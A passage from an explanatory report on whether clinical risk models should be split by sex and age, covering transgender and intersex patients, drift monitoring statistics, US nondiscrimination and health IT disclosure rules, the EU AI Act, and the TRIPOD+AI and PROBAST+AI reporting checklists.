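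For some outcomes, averaging the predictions of a men's model and a women's model can underestimate a transgender patient's risk. In *Cross-sex Hormones and Acute Cardiovascular Events in Transgender Persons*, Getahun and colleagues (2018) followed 2,842 transfeminine and 2,118 transmasculine members of an American health system. Over eight years, the transfeminine group had about 17 more cases of venous blood clots per 1,000 people than comparable cisgender men, and about 14 more than comparable cisgender women. An average of the two models' predictions could not reproduce a risk higher than both. The model would need hormone treatment as a separate predictor, but few hospitals have enough transgender patients to estimate its weight.

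There is even less evidence on risk scores for intersex patients. People with complete androgen insensitivity, for example, have XY chromosomes and testosterone in the male range, but their bodies cannot respond to it, and their records usually list them as female. Choosing a formula by chromosomes would therefore give a different result from choosing it by birth records. Showing both predictions, with a note that neither has been tested in patients like them, is more honest than choosing one without saying so.

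### Seven models to maintain

A hospital that splits patients by two sexes and three age bands needs six models, plus a fallback model. Each of the seven needs validation, calibration, monitoring and documentation, which makes 28 tasks instead of four. Splitting adds more repair work than checking work, because a hospital with a single model should still check its results in all six groups. If the laboratory changes its troponin test, for instance, the team has to examine, correct and release every model that uses troponin.

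More tests also mean more false alarms. If the team tests calibration in each of six strata once a year at the 5% level, and all six models are well calibrated, the chance of at least one false alarm each year is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

A larger difficulty is how slowly a real drift shows up. Suppose a model predicts E events over some period, and the true number is now r times as high. For uncommon outcomes, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √E if the model is still right, and √(rE) if it has drifted. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drift at the 5% level, the team needs to wait until

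E = ((1.96 + 0.84√r) / (r − 1))²

The table applies this to a stratum in which the model predicts 20 events a year and to a hospital with 400 overall:

| Observed/expected after the drift | Predicted events needed | Stratum with 20 a year | All patients, 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 807 | 40 years | 2 years |
| 1.2 | 207 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 36 | 21 months | 33 days |
| 2.0 | 10 | 6 months | 9 days |

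These times assume that the team tests only once, at the end of the wait, and that outcomes are known immediately, as with death in hospital. A team that tests every month needs a stricter limit to avoid false alarms, so it must wait longer. With a ten-year risk score, the team must also wait years for patients' outcomes.

The overall count detects drift quickly only when the drift affects everyone. If the ratio rises to 1.5 in the small stratum alone, the hospital's total rises from 400 to 410 a year, and the overall check would take about 32 years to detect the change. The hospital therefore needs both checks, whichever design it uses.

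A hospital with separate models can still add up their predictions and compare the total with the number of events observed across all patients. If a new treatment lowers death rates by a similar proportion in every stratum, this comparison will show the drop within months. The team can then apply one correction to all the models instead of waiting a decade for enough data from the smallest stratum.

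Partial pooling also works for corrections limited to one stratum. Suppose 30 events occur in a year where the model predicted 20, while the other strata are on target. The logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted events has a variance of about 1/30, or 0.033. If real drifts typically differ between strata by about 10%, τ² is 0.01 and the stratum's own result gets a weight of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.033), or 0.23. The team would raise the stratum's predictions by about 10% rather than the full 50%, and raise them further if the excess continued.

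### United States: the duty on hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". According to the regulation's preamble (available from GovInfo), the term covers paper flowcharts and equations as well as AI, if a provider uses them to support clinical decisions.

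The regulation prohibits discrimination through such tools. It also requires a provider to make "reasonable efforts" to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each (text reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024). McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025) gives the effective date as May 1, 2025. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirms in a letter to providers that the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

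According to the preamble, the department's civil rights office judges each complaint on its facts. To decide whether a provider tried hard enough to identify its tools, the office may consider the provider's size and resources, whether it customized the tools, what the developer disclosed, and whether the provider has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital that builds its own six models would therefore have little excuse for not knowing how they use sex and age. A provider is liable for its own use of a tool, whether or not the developer is also liable.

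Using sex or age as an input is lawful if it does not result in discrimination. According to the preamble, race is "highly suspect" as an input, while age is more likely to have a clinical purpose. For age, a provider's efforts to avoid discrimination may consist of showing that the input is clinically indicated or fits evidence-based practice. The passage doesn't compare sex with race or age, so a hospital would be wise to keep the same kind of evidence for sex as for age.

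Separate models probably fall under the same duties. A women's formula may have no input for sex, but the hospital uses sex to select it, so arguing that sex is not an input would be a weak defence. The most useful evidence is a comparison on the same patients showing that no group gets worse predictions from its separate model than from a single model that includes sex and age. A model that omits both may escape the duty to identify tools that use protected characteristics, because providers need not find every indirect measure of them. The general prohibition on discrimination, including discrimination through proxies, still applies to it.

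Separate thresholds carry more legal risk because they can give two patients with the same predicted risk different care. The preamble's example is an older kidney function equation that adjusted for race, so that Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure than others to qualify for the same care. A threshold has a clinical justification if it is based on documented differences in benefit and harm or corrects a known miscalibration. A threshold chosen only to equalize error rates is harder to defend, especially if it leaves more men untreated, as the sex-specific thresholds did in the ankle study. The preamble allows tools that address health disparities, as long as their use is not itself discriminatory.

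On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi vacated provisions of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity (*Tennessee v. Kennedy*), according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The vacated provisions do not include section 92.210 or the regulation's separate reference to intersex traits, and the rest of the regulation remains in force. The department will not enforce the vacated provisions, so a transgender patient assigned to an unsuitable formula has less federal protection than the 2024 text suggests.

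In July 2026 HHS also ended liability for unintentional disparate impact under its Title VI rules. Those rules cover race, colour and national origin, so the change does not directly affect models split by sex or age.

### United States: the disclosure rules that end in December

In the Section 1557 preamble, HHS assumes that hospitals can learn what is in a commercial tool from disclosures required by a second set of rules, HTI-1. Those rules required certified health record software that supplied a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended population, training data, validation and monitoring plans.

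The federal health IT office (ONC) has now removed these requirements in its 2026 rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, known as HTI-5. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that developers also no longer have to apply and review risk management for these tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety should be left to the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule.

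The argument about clinicians has some merit, but some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the main readers of the disclosures were hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams. After December 28, the hospital must still make reasonable efforts, but the developer no longer has this federal duty to supply the information. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again at each model update. For separate models, the contract should also require the developer to state which sex field selects the formula, what happens when that field is empty, how many outcome events each stratum contributed, and whether thresholds differ.

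### European Union: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's approval under device law. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this approval. The Act separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Software that a hospital builds only for its own use is subject to different rules under device law and needs a separate legal check.

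Article 10 requires the provider, usually the manufacturer, to examine its data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Article 13 requires instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor any high-risk system they use and, if they control the input data, to ensure that the data suit the system's purpose.

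These rules don't forbid using sex or age as an input, nor do they require a single model. Data from women alone can be representative of the patients a women's model is intended for. But a manufacturer that uses separate models has to show that the data for each one are adequate, which will be hardest where outcomes are rare. Article 10 also gives limited permission to process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias. Sex and age are not in that category under EU data protection law, though the health records that contain them are.

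The Act sets no rule on separate thresholds, so their legality depends on discrimination law. The recitals of Directive 2004/113, on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services, state that differences in health care resulting from physical differences between the sexes are not discrimination. This supports separate thresholds based on different benefits or harms, but offers little support for thresholds that only equalize error rates. EU legislation on age discrimination deals mainly with employment, so a hospital using age-specific thresholds has to look mostly to national law.

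As adopted in 2024, the Act applies the high-risk duties to the separate list, which includes emergency triage, from August 2, 2026, and to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027 for the list and August 2, 2028 for medical devices. A further proposal, in December 2025, would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its high-risk duties do not apply directly. Because these amendments affect both the dates and the duties, anyone planning a launch needs to check the current consolidated text.

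### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask about subgroups

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Under the checklist, researchers should describe known health inequalities between sociodemographic groups, any steps they took to make the model fair, and any recalibration for particular groups. They should report performance with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups. They should also explain how users should handle poor or unavailable input data. For models separated by sex, this includes what to do when a patient's sex isn't recorded.

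The checklist doesn't require a comparison between separate models and a global one, so authors who recommend splitting should add it themselves.

PROBAST+AI, the checklist for judging studies of prediction models, covers the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, including whether researchers defined and measured the outcome the same way for everyone. Consistent measurement matters for comparisons by sex because doctors may investigate women and men differently. Reviewers have to apply the checklist to each model separately, because one paper can contain a sound model for older men and an unreliable one for young women, fitted by the same method to far fewer events.
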